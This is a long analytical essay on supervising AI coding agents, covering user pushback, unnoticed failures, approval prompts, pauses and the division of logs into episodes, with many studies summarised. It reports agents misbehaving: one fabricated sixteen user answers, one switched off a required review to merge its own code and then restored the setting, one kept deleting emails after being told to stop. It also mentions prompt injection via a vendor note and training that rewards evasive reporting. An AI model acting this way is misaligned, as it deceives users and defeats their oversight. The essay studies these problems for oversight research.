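The model that labeled the full dataset was much less accurate. On 100 prompts whose labels the annotators had settled together, it chose the right category 67% of the time and distinguished pushback from other prompts 79% of the time. A larger model reached 74% and 83%, but Baumann and colleagues chose the smaller one because it was much cheaper to run on long transcripts.

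With an error rate of 21%, the true pushback rate could differ considerably from the headline figure. If the model was equally accurate on pushback and on other prompts, the true rate would be about 43%. If all its errors went in one direction, the rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The model was instructed to lean toward a pushback category when it was uncertain and the prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "undo", which may have raised the figure. Pushback would still be common and clarifying questions rare after any of these corrections.

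Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46% of turns whether the user wrote all of a session's committed code, both the user and the agent contributed, or the agent wrote at least 99% of it ("vibe coding"). Users were evidently not passive even when they left nearly all the coding to the agent.

But vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the human and the agent both contributed and 0.12 when the human wrote everything. An automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and the three groups may have been writing different sorts of code, which could explain part of the difference. Still, if users pushed back more when the code had more vulnerabilities, vibe coders should have pushed back more than the others. A user can easily see that a button doesn't work, but usually has to read the code to find a security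 hole.

Users interrupt an agent less often than they push back in other ways, but interruptions are better evidence of where it went wrong because they come while the agent is working. If the user had stopped the agent right after L8, an overseer would have had little to search. The tool call that ends an agent's planning stage makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often step in after seeing a plan and before the agent carries it out.

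### What an agent's response to pushback shows

When somebody accepts a correction, that suggests the correction was right. At L12 the agent reverts the schema, which looks like an admission that the correction at L11 was justified. But the reversal is useful evidence only if the agent wouldn't have done the same after an unjustified complaint.

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested this with 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable math problems. An unsolvable problem might be to work out how many apples somebody has left without being told how many they started with. In each four-turn dialogue, the user posed a problem, the model answered, the user challenged the answer, and the model replied.

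They challenged the model's answers with three questions. The first was "Are you sure?", the second was whether the model's specific answer was correct, and the third was whether the answer shouldn't be 36, a number they had chosen because it was never right.

A good model should give the right answer to a solvable problem and keep it when challenged. It should also say when a problem has no answer, which Lachenmaier and colleagues count as initiating repair because the model points out a problem with the question. The ranges in the table cover the three challenges, and the last column gives the average across them.

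| Model | Solvable: right at first | Solvable: kept the right answer when challenged | Unsolvable: handled properly at first | Unsolvable: handled properly after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 42% | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | 45% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | 40% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 18% | 54% |

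All five models gave a number for more than half of the unsolvable problems, though many of these answers also mentioned that something was wrong with the question. An automatic classifier found such a mention in 70% of these answers from Claude, 60% from GPT-4o and 42% from Phi-4. These figures are approximate because the classifier was right only about 75% of the time.

The models reacted to challenges in very different ways. GPT-4o hardly ever abandoned a right answer, but it also repeated more than 70% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but it abandoned at least three in ten of its right ones. (The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek an accuracy of only 37% on solvable problems after the challenge. This can't be correct if it kept over half of its right answers, so the table leaves out that column.)

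Claude was steady on solvable problems but easy to mislead on unsolvable ones, where it gave the suggested answer of 36 more often than any other model (1,127 times). The suggestion swayed every model except GPT-4o.

A changed answer from DeepSeek is weak evidence that the user was right to object, and an unchanged one from GPT-4o is weak evidence that the user was wrong. An overseer who treats L12 as confirmation of L11 therefore needs to know how readily that model changes its answers when users object. The better check here is L1, which states the condition.

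These models are well behind current ones, and they had no tools, whereas an agent asked "Are you sure?" can run the test again. The challenges also differ from third-position repair as Schegloff describes it, although Lachenmaier and colleagues use the term. "Are you sure?" questions the answer rather than correcting how the model understood the question. The experiment therefore tests how models handle complaints more than how they recover from misunderstandings.

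### When users say nothing

Silence is harder to interpret than an objection. In conversation, someone who moves on after a reply has usually heard it, but a user who moves on after an agent reports "Fixed" may not have looked at the work.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman described a similar problem in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), where she studied people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, but they interpreted its next display as a response to whatever they had just done. If it moved on to the next instruction, they took this as proof that they had made no mistake, even when they had. An overseer who treats a user's next request as approval of the agent's work makes the same mistake, except that here the user is the one who moves on.

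Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users don't react to failures. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it marked 63% as containing a failure. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user reacted, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others.

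The 79% figure includes conversations with only one user message, which made up 63% of all conversations. In those, the user wrote nothing after the response, so they may have noticed the failure and left without the log showing it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. This figure is better for judging the next-turn procedure, because those conversations had a next turn to read.

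The same limitation applies to their test of newer models. They had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the old opening messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and almost all the remaining failures were invisible. But nobody replied to these new answers, so almost no failure could have been visible. The test is good evidence that newer models fail less often, but not that users still overlook the failures.

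The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on whether and how a conversation had failed (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same short summary of signals, such as "user corrects AI", that models had extracted beforehand. That agreement doesn't show that the summary was right, and when the two models read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62, and to 0.46 for the "invisible" label alone.

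Users of coding agents probably notice more failures. Among the ten most common subjects in Potts and Sudhof's data, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They attribute this to users who can check the result and are willing to object. But the records of coding sessions have gaps too. SWE-chat links its logs to saved code, so a session may be missing if the user abandoned the agent's work completely. Tang and colleagues excluded problems that developers fixed without comment. They point out that people tend to complain when an agent disobeys an instruction but may correct a small coding error themselves, so their table probably understates how common faulty code is.

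An overseer can find failures that users don't mention by comparing what the agent told the user with what its tools returned. The research organization Transluce did this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), using 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own internal work. It used a language model to look for "overselling", where an agent's message would give a reasonable user too favorable a picture of the work, and "monitor evasion", where an agent weakened a check on its work without permission. It then used a second model to argue against each severe case and filter out false alarms.

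Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. These rates exclude milder cases. Almost half of the severe evasion occurred in one user's sessions, perhaps because that user had set unusually explicit review rules.

In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each, saved these choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user wrote that they were confused about why nobody had asked them anything. This message exposed the whole failure, but only after the agent had invented all sixteen answers, and only because the user happened to read the summary.

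In another session, a project required a human review before anyone could merge code. The agent told the user "Merging now", switched off the requirement, merged its own work and switched the requirement back on, so the settings looked the same as before. The user could have found this in the project's history, but the agent's message gave them no reason to look there.

The study still relied on users' reactions in some cases, because without the full code there was no other way to judge the agent's work.

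### Training a model on what users say next

A developer with millions of conversations could train a model on users' follow-up messages without paying anyone to label them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They calculate how the probability of each piece of the model's original response changes when the model is shown the user's next message beforehand.

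Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_i$ for the $i$-th token of the response, $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it, and $o$ for the user's next message. The training signal for that token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

If adding $o$ to the model's context makes the token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers the token's probability. If adding $o$ makes the token more likely, training raises its probability. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer and complains when the model adds a short explanation, so the signal penalizes the extra words.

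In principle, this could solve the problem of finding L8 from L11. Suppose the model gives the token that begins the schema edit a probability of 0.30 without the objection in its context and 0.03 with it. The signal for that token is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. If a token in the parser edit goes from 0.40 to 0.44, its signal is about +0.1. The complaint would then count heavily against L8 but not against L6, even though nobody had labeled either step. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method only on chat responses, so it might not work this well on a long series of tool calls. The model must also infer what the user is complaining about, which would be hard if the user wrote only "that's wrong".

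They trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller version gained more on helpfulness but got slightly worse at hard math and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model gained less and also got slightly worse at math and coding. Models can therefore learn something from users' corrections, though the improvements are mostly modest.

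The method gets no training signal from conversations that end after one response. When a user changed the subject, the signal was usually close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. If the user had missed the schema edit and asked for documentation, training would have left the model as likely as before to make such edits, or made it slightly more likely.

A more serious risk is that a model learns to avoid complaints without avoiding errors. Suppose a developer subtracts a point for every complaint. If an agent makes 20 errors in 100 sessions and users notice and object to half of them, it loses ten points. It can cut this loss to five by making only ten errors, or by making the same 20 but describing its work so that users notice only a quarter of them. Both changes earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to learn. If the only aim is to avoid L11, "Fixed." is a better report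 for the agent in the example than "Fixed, but I changed the schema".

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues should be less vulnerable to this than a simple penalty, because it doesn't reward silence much and is based on what the model would have done if it had seen the objection. A model told that the user cared about the schema would most naturally leave it alone, but it might also admit less. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' follow-ups could reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method can't by itself tell good signals from bad ones. Their benchmarks didn't test whether the trained models hid more from users.

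Some indirect evidence suggests that the risk is real. Tang and colleagues found that problems per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but that violated constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. They suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* likewise raises the possibility that some training environments reward the appearance of success, and that the resulting behavior carries over into real work. Inaccurate reports may not have become more frequent, since problems overall became less common, and neither source shows that training on users' reactions caused them.

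A falling rate of pushback may mean that the agent is making fewer errors or that users are catching fewer of them. To find out which, a developer has to check the agent's work in a random sample of sessions where users didn't push back.

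## What becomes of turn-taking when an agent works for minutes or hours between messages?

Between L3 and L10 of the example session, the agent makes six tool calls and the user has nothing to reply to. A person who talked for that long would pass many transition-relevance places, where the listener could take over, ask a question or say "mhm". An agent's turn can last far longer and offer no such place until it ends.

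### What a waiting user lacks

Listeners can predict the end of a turn because its grammar shows what is still to come, but an agent's run has no such grammar. After the parser edit at L6, only a test seems to remain, but the test fails and the work continues, as it might for an hour in a larger project. People who want to tell a long story have a similar problem. Sacks observed that they usually announce the story first, which gets listeners to wait and shows them what will count as the end. An agent's plan or to-do list can do the same, but only until something unexpected happens, as at L7.

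Listeners also hear each word as the speaker says it. Many agents display their actions as they take them, but people can't always follow them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operate websites. Supervision helped them avoid manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but a split screen forced them to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions. They often avoided a manipulation without noticing it.

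Speaker and listener also share a sense of when the listener may start speaking. A user can usually stop an agent at any moment, but doesn't know which moment matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people tried three commercial and open-source agents. Six said they could take control but were still unsure when to check. One said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

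The agent's silence resembles a long delay before an answer, except that the user has no reason to take it as a sign of reluctance. It isn't a lapse in the conversation analysts' sense, because nobody is obliged to speak during a lapse, whereas the user's request at L1 leaves a result due.

Real lapses can follow the agent's report. Schegloff and Sacks described people who share a living room, an office or a car as being in "a continuing state of incipient talk". Such people can fall silent and start talking again without goodbyes or greetings. Someone who keeps a coding agent open all day is in a similar position. After L15 the user could go to lunch, come back and ask for the documentation, and nothing in the wording would show the break. To divide such a record into sessions, overseers therefore have to rely on software events, such as the user closing the window, or on an arbitrary time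 limit.

### How long agents work between messages

Most agent turns are short. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it.

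Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each user prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some prompts led to over 100 actions. At 240 words a minute, that output would take ten minutes to read. This comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but few users can be reading everything as it appears.

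The same study had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. An overseer can't rely on that division, as the schema edit shows. The choice of which file to edit was an execution decision, but it overrode a condition the user had set during planning.

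Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In the February study, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more turns (9%, against 5% for newer users). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

However, the interruption rates depend heavily on the unit used to count them. In the June study, a prompt led to about 12 actions in sessions where the user seemed expert at the task and about five where the user seemed a novice. If experienced users of the tool have turns as long as the experts' and new users have turns as long as the novices', then for every 100 actions, experienced users interrupt 0.75 times and new users interrupt once. This comparison is only suggestive, because someone can be expert at a task but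 new to the tool. Still, experienced users might interrupt more turns simply because their turns are longer.

These approval figures are also going out of date, because the permission prompt is no longer the usual point at which many users intervene in the agent's work. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic then made its automated classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

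### Places to come in

The work itself has no shared transition-relevance places, so designers have to create them. The table shows where the main kinds would fall in the example session.

| Way in | Who starts it | Where it would come in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The software | Before each action that needs approval, possibly including L8 |
| Plan approval | The agent | After L3, before any work |
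| Question | The agent | L2, and ideally again before L8 |
| Interruption | The user | Any time after L3, if the user is watching |
| Pause before the first code edit | The software | Before L6 |
| Review of the result | The user | After L10 |

Only a permission prompt, a second question or a well-timed interruption would stop the schema edit. The agent has no reason to mention the schema in the plan it writes after L3, because it turns to the schema only after the test fails at L7.

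### Approving one action at a time

A permission prompt arrives in time, but it may lack information the reviewer needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Midway through, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's condition. Anthropic acknowledges the same weakness in its study of isolated API calls.

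Hossain and colleagues had each of 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 actions, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original condition and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
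| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seemed to help further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points over the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest prompts approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions. Stating the combined effect therefore gave no visible advantage in the cases where it is most needed, though 30 decisions are too few to rule one out. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in normal use, so real users would probably check less carefully.

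The schema edit would be an easier case, because a prompt that put the user's words from L1 next to the proposed edit would show the conflict without any history.

Letting users decide in advance about whole categories of action can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on a model's review, and the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

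The standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than the model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. Yan concludes that people will state a preference but often won't commit to a rule that settles later cases.

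Requiring approval for every action did comparatively well here, but the simulated day had only 18 prompts. The paid testers in Anthropic's study, described earlier, did worst after 50 or more prompts. The classifier Anthropic tested on the same dangerous commands blocked 89% of them, far more than the testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many requests can make an agent less safe. An attacker could flood the reviewer with requests on purpose.

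Refusals cause a different problem, because a "no" can reject one action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and they recommend that tools distinguish between the two. If the user clicked "no" at L8 to refuse a whole phase of work, the agent could reasonably conclude that only this step was refused and that it should change the schema in some other way. People who say no in conversation usually give a reason, and permission prompts need to let users give one too.

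### Approving a plan

A plan lets a person decide on many steps at once. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies that involved a plan, but these strategies didn't improve people's success at stepping in as much once a problematic action was visible.

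This makes sense if a plan mainly helps by setting the agent's direction. But the user can't tell from the plan when the agent has left that direction, and the plan leaves out most details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one call. A plan would protect the schema better if the software compared each later step with the plan and asked the user again when the agent departed from it.

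### Questions and interruptions

An agent comes closest to an ordinary change of speaker when it asks a question, because it selects the user to speak next and an answer is then due. In the February study, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it asked more often than users interrupted it. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, interruptions were slightly more common than requests for clarification.

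Anthropic also had a model classify why agents and users stopped the work. Agents stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of their stops), and only 11% of their stops were to get approval before an action. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or correct something (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. An interruption therefore does not necessarily mean the agent made an error, and an overseer should read what the user wrote next before blaming the step that came before it.

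An interruption also works only if the software enforces it. Yan cites a case in which a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued after being told to stop. An agent that ignores an interruption can keep taking actions like these, whereas a speaker who ignores one in conversation can at most keep talking.

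### How often to check

If neither the agent nor the user is good at choosing when to check the work, the software can schedule the checks. Zhou and colleagues treat this scheduling as a problem of saving time. Their participants handled errors in a regular order: they checked the work, diagnosed the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. Frequent checks waste time when nothing is wrong, but the later an error is found, the more work the agent has to redo.

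A simplified version of the problem shows what determines the best interval. Suppose a check takes $c$ seconds, a step takes $r$ seconds to redo, and each step has a small probability $p$ of an error that the next check will catch. If the user checks every $k$ steps, the cost per step is roughly

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{p\,r\,k}{2},$$

because an error happens on average halfway between two checks. This is smallest when $k = \sqrt{2c/(pr)}$. With checks of 30 seconds, steps of 20 seconds and an error in 3% of steps, the user should check every ten steps. If the agent made only a quarter as many errors, the interval would double to 20.

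In the main experiment, 48 participants tried two ways of checking an agent's work: on a schedule set by Zhou and colleagues' model, and only once at the end. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the schedule, and 39 participants preferred it. Zhou and colleagues designed their approach for agents that often failed at multi-step tasks, so with today's better agents the best checks would be further apart.

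The calculation assumes that users can redo bad work and that they notice errors when they check. But some damage is irreversible, and users can check work without noticing its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants tested and inspected agents' finished work but missed silent defects because their checks never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. Participants were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

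### Pausing before the first code edit

Software can pause an agent when it attempts a particular kind of action, instead of after a set number of steps. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have converged on pausing before consequential actions. The difficulty is deciding which actions are consequential. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's first attempt to edit the project's source code as the boundary, which software can detect without judgment.

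They examined 500 recorded runs of the coding model Qwen3-coder. In the 476 runs that contained such an edit, it came a median of 60% of the way through. Before it, the agent mostly read files, ran commands and tried to reproduce the bug. Their system blocks the edit and sends the record so far to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes one plan for the repair. The agent then continues with that plan.

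In one of the three agent programs tested, this raised the share of solved tasks from 50.2% to 65.0%. A rival system that repeatedly reviewed the run solved 67.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and its reviews cost nearly nine times as much.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether it mattered where the agent was paused. They restored failed runs to different points and gave the agent a new plan at each.

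| Point where the agent received a plan | Tasks solved, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the run | 43 |
| At the last recorded reasoning before the first code edit | 56 |
| Immediately before the first code edit | 50 |
| After 90% of the run | 50 |

The early point did worst, perhaps because the agent hadn't yet found enough for a good plan, but none of the differences from the second row was significant. The source of the plan mattered much more. In a set of 223 failed runs, the agent recovered 79 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, 12 with a plan from another copy of its own model and 9 with no plan. A pause therefore helps only if the reviewer has something useful to add. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show what a person would contribute.

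In the example, the system would pause before L6, when the agent is about to make a sensible change to the parser. It pauses only once, so the schema edit at L8 would go ahead. The first code edit is a good place to give an agent direction, but pausing there doesn't protect a particular condition. To do that, the software would have to pause before any schema edit and recognize the edit in whatever form it takes. Some agents in the study changed code through shell commands, which the system didn't intercept.

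Software can also intervene without pausing the agent. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model reads a coding agent's record at fixed intervals while the agent works. If the model finds a problem, such as a repeated action or an ignored instruction, the system inserts advice into the agent's context after a later step. Another model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs with one such intervention.

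Users don't see these interventions. If the agent reverted the schema after L9, the user might think it had noticed its own mistake. Reviewers need the hidden messages in the record, or they will misread who corrected whom.

### Messages that arrive during the work

When a user types while the agent is working, the order of the messages may not show which one answers which, a well-known problem in text chat. Garcia and Jacobs (1999) studied typed discussions in which people could read a message only after its writer had sent it, so a reply could appear below an unrelated message, and two neighboring messages could look like a question and answer when they weren't.

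Suppose that while the agent is running the test at L9, the user in the example asks whether the fix affects the schema. If the agent's "Fixed." appears directly below the question, it looks like a reassuring answer. But the agent may have written it without having received the question. An annotator who pairs neighboring messages would then record that the agent had lied.

Logs can solve this problem better than recordings of human talk, because the software can record exactly which text the model received before it wrote each message. An overseer should order messages by what the agent had received, as well as by when they appeared on the screen. This ordering also helps with queued messages, which some software holds until the agent finishes and other software inserts into the current turn.

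Voice agents have to decide whether a sound is a message. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) analyzed videos of museum visitors with a talking robot in 2022 and of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025. In both settings, people arranged their talk around the risk that anything they said would set off a response, even if they were speaking to somebody else.

This happens because most such agents detect the end of a turn by waiting for silence. They may stop talking when the user says "uh huh" and then answer it, although a human speaker would take it as encouragement to go on. They may also start to reply when the user pauses mid-sentence. Some speech models avoid this by predicting the end of a turn from wording and intonation, and "full-duplex" models can listen while they speak. Almost no commercial products used such systems when Rudaz and colleagues wrote.

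Voice agents that listened while speaking would come much closer to human turn-taking, but this wouldn't help with long stretches of work. An agent that spends ten minutes on tool calls isn't speaking, so the user has no turn to follow as it unfolds. Typed agents share part of the voice agents' problem, since a user who types "hm, odd" during a run may only be thinking aloud, but the software may pass it to the agent as an instruction.

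### Several agents at once

A conversation with four or more people can split into two, each with its own turns. Agent work can also split, when a main agent, or orchestrator, gives parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel. At the highest level in Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an orchestrator works through a list of tasks continuously and people step in only when something fails.

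When several subagents work at the same time, their steps have no single order of turns. If one subagent repairs the parser while another writes the documentation, a log sorted by time will mix their steps, and dividing it at any point will probably split a subagent's task. The obvious remedy is to keep a separate record for each subagent and link it to the instruction that started it. The instruction and the result then form a pair, much like a request and its answer.

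This arrangement can hide who authorized an action. Anthropic notes that in a subagent's record, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorized it. Suppose the orchestrator passes on the request to make the date test pass but leaves out the condition about the schema. A reviewer who reads only the subagent's record would find a clear request, a schema edit and a passing test, but no violation.

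Anthropic's classifier checks the orchestrator's instruction to a subagent when it is handed over, while the record still shows that an agent wrote it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's full history before the subagent returns its result. This second check can only attach a warning for the orchestrator, so the first matters more for preventing harm.

A person who supervises several agents also receives their questions and permission prompts in whatever order they arrive. Each may concern a different task and depend on conditions from a different conversation. Participants in the approval studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan saw one request at a time, so the studies probably underestimate how often someone supervising several agents would approve something they shouldn't.

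## How can a long run of tool calls be divided when nobody is speaking?

Between L4 and L9 of the example session, no message marks where one piece of work ends and the next begins. The software records six steps, but a person describing the work would probably name only two or three things the agent did. Psychologists have studied how people make such divisions when they watch someone do a task, such as washing dishes or building a model.

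### How people divide what they watch

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Barker criticized researchers for cutting up behavior to suit their own purposes. He distinguished "behavior units", which occur naturally in what people do, from "behavior tesserae", fragments that an investigator creates or selects (Newtson, 1977, *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*). A tool call is closer to a tessera, because the software's design determines where it starts and stops.

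In 1963, a researcher named Dickman had people watch a film and then divide a stack of cards, each describing one small action from it, into groups that each formed one "happening". This task is much like dividing an agent's log. People agreed better than chance at half of the possible dividing points. They disagreed elsewhere mainly because some chose larger units than others within a hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

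In Newtson's method, published in 1973, people press a button as they watch, whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and a different one has begun. The experimenter can ask them to mark the largest units that seem natural or the smallest.

Viewers generally agree well about where the boundaries are, according to a review by Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007), in *Event Perception*. Newtson also found that individual viewers were highly reliable when they divided the same film again five weeks later, and *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment* (2026) cites a study that found consistent boundaries after a year.

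The number of units people mark is less stable. In one of Newtson's experiments, men watched a video of someone building a tower against the clock. Viewers with no money at stake marked about 21 units on average, while those who stood to win two dollars if the builder succeeded marked about 12. In another experiment, viewers who saw an unexpected action in a film divided the rest of it more finely. An overseer who wants comparable counts therefore has to tell annotators how large a unit should be.

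The size of the units can also affect judgments of the person being watched. When Newtson told viewers to mark small units, they were more confident in their judgments and more likely to attribute the behavior to the actor's character. Later correlational studies gave mixed results. If the effect is real and extends to agents, a reviewer who reads a run step by step may blame the agent's dispositions for something another reviewer would blame on the task.

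Small units usually fit inside large ones. In several experiments that Zacks and colleagues review, people divided the same activity twice, once coarsely and once finely, and the coarse boundaries tended to fall close to fine ones. An overseer may therefore be able to divide one record at two levels, using small units to find a particular action and large ones to understand it.

### Why a new unit seems to begin

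Zacks and colleagues explain these boundaries with *event segmentation theory*. A viewer maintains an "event model", a mental representation of what is happening now, and uses it to predict what will happen next. The viewer keeps the same model while its predictions are accurate. When prediction error rises sharply, the viewer updates the model and experiences the start of a new event.

Their example is a man who scrapes plates before washing them. After two plates, a viewer expects him to scrape a third. When he finishes the last plate, his next action is harder to predict, and the viewer perceives a boundary. The theory assumes that this happens on several timescales at once. A small, brief rise in prediction error between plates marks a fine boundary, and a larger, longer one at the end of the washing-up marks a coarse boundary.

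In the example session, a reader who expects the parser edit to work would be surprised when the test fails at L7, so event segmentation theory would predict that this reader perceives a boundary around L7 or L8. A reader who had spotted a flaw in the edit would expect the failure and might perceive no boundary there.

Researchers still disagree about the role of prediction error, but the button-press findings don't depend on the answer. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, argue that the stability of the context matters more than prediction error for how people divide their memories. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (2026) describes which signal triggers a new event model as an open question.

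### From watching people to reading logs

People can also find events without seeing anyone move. In one study that Zacks and colleagues describe, readers divided written accounts of a child's day published by Barker and Herbert Wright. Raters had marked each clause where the time, place, characters or objects, causes, or intentions changed. Readers tended to start a new event at these clauses, and did so more often when several things changed at once. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events* (2025), viewers also agreed more than chance would predict on where to divide animated data maps, which showed no people.

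In experiments with moving shapes, movement predicted the boundaries people marked between small units better than those between large ones, which suggests that large units depend more on something else, such as goals. An agent's log has no movement, but the software already records the small units. The reader has to work out the large ones from the agent's apparent goals.

That takes knowledge many readers lack. Newcomers to baseball may be surprised when the players run off the field at the end of an inning, though fans know why. Most adults know how people wash dishes, but someone who can't read code may not know whether L8 continues the work of L6 or starts something new.

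Reading a log surely also takes more deliberate thought than dividing familiar human behavior into units, which seems to take little. Newtson had some viewers count backwards from 100 while they marked units. They marked nearly as many as other viewers (42 against 45), although they later remembered less of what they had seen.

Barker and Wright trusted the units that observers perceive because people usually respond appropriately to one another, so the units they perceive must have some basis in the other person's behavior. But people have much less experience with agents, and an agent may do things in an order that no human would. Several reviewers could agree on a boundary because it would make sense for a human programmer, even if nothing changed in how the agent was working.

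Conversation analysts also study units larger than a pair of turns and its expansions. An *activity* is a recognizable kind of joint work, such as a doctor taking a patient's history. A *project* is a course of action that someone pursues over several turns. In the ladder conversation, Ana's project starts at T1, before she has asked for anything, and Ben's replies show how he understands it. Between L4 and L9 the agent deals only with tools, so there are no replies to show how anyone understands its project. Either the agent has to name its projects as it works, or an observer has to infer them afterwards.

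### An agent that declares its hypotheses

Wei (2026) used the first option in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*. The agent had to state each new hypothesis about the cause of the problem on adopting it, and each statement opened a new phase. A hypothesis had to be something that evidence could support or refute, so a plan to read a file didn't count.

Formally, phase $k$ is

$$\phi_k = (x_k, h_k, A_k, E_k, b_k).$$

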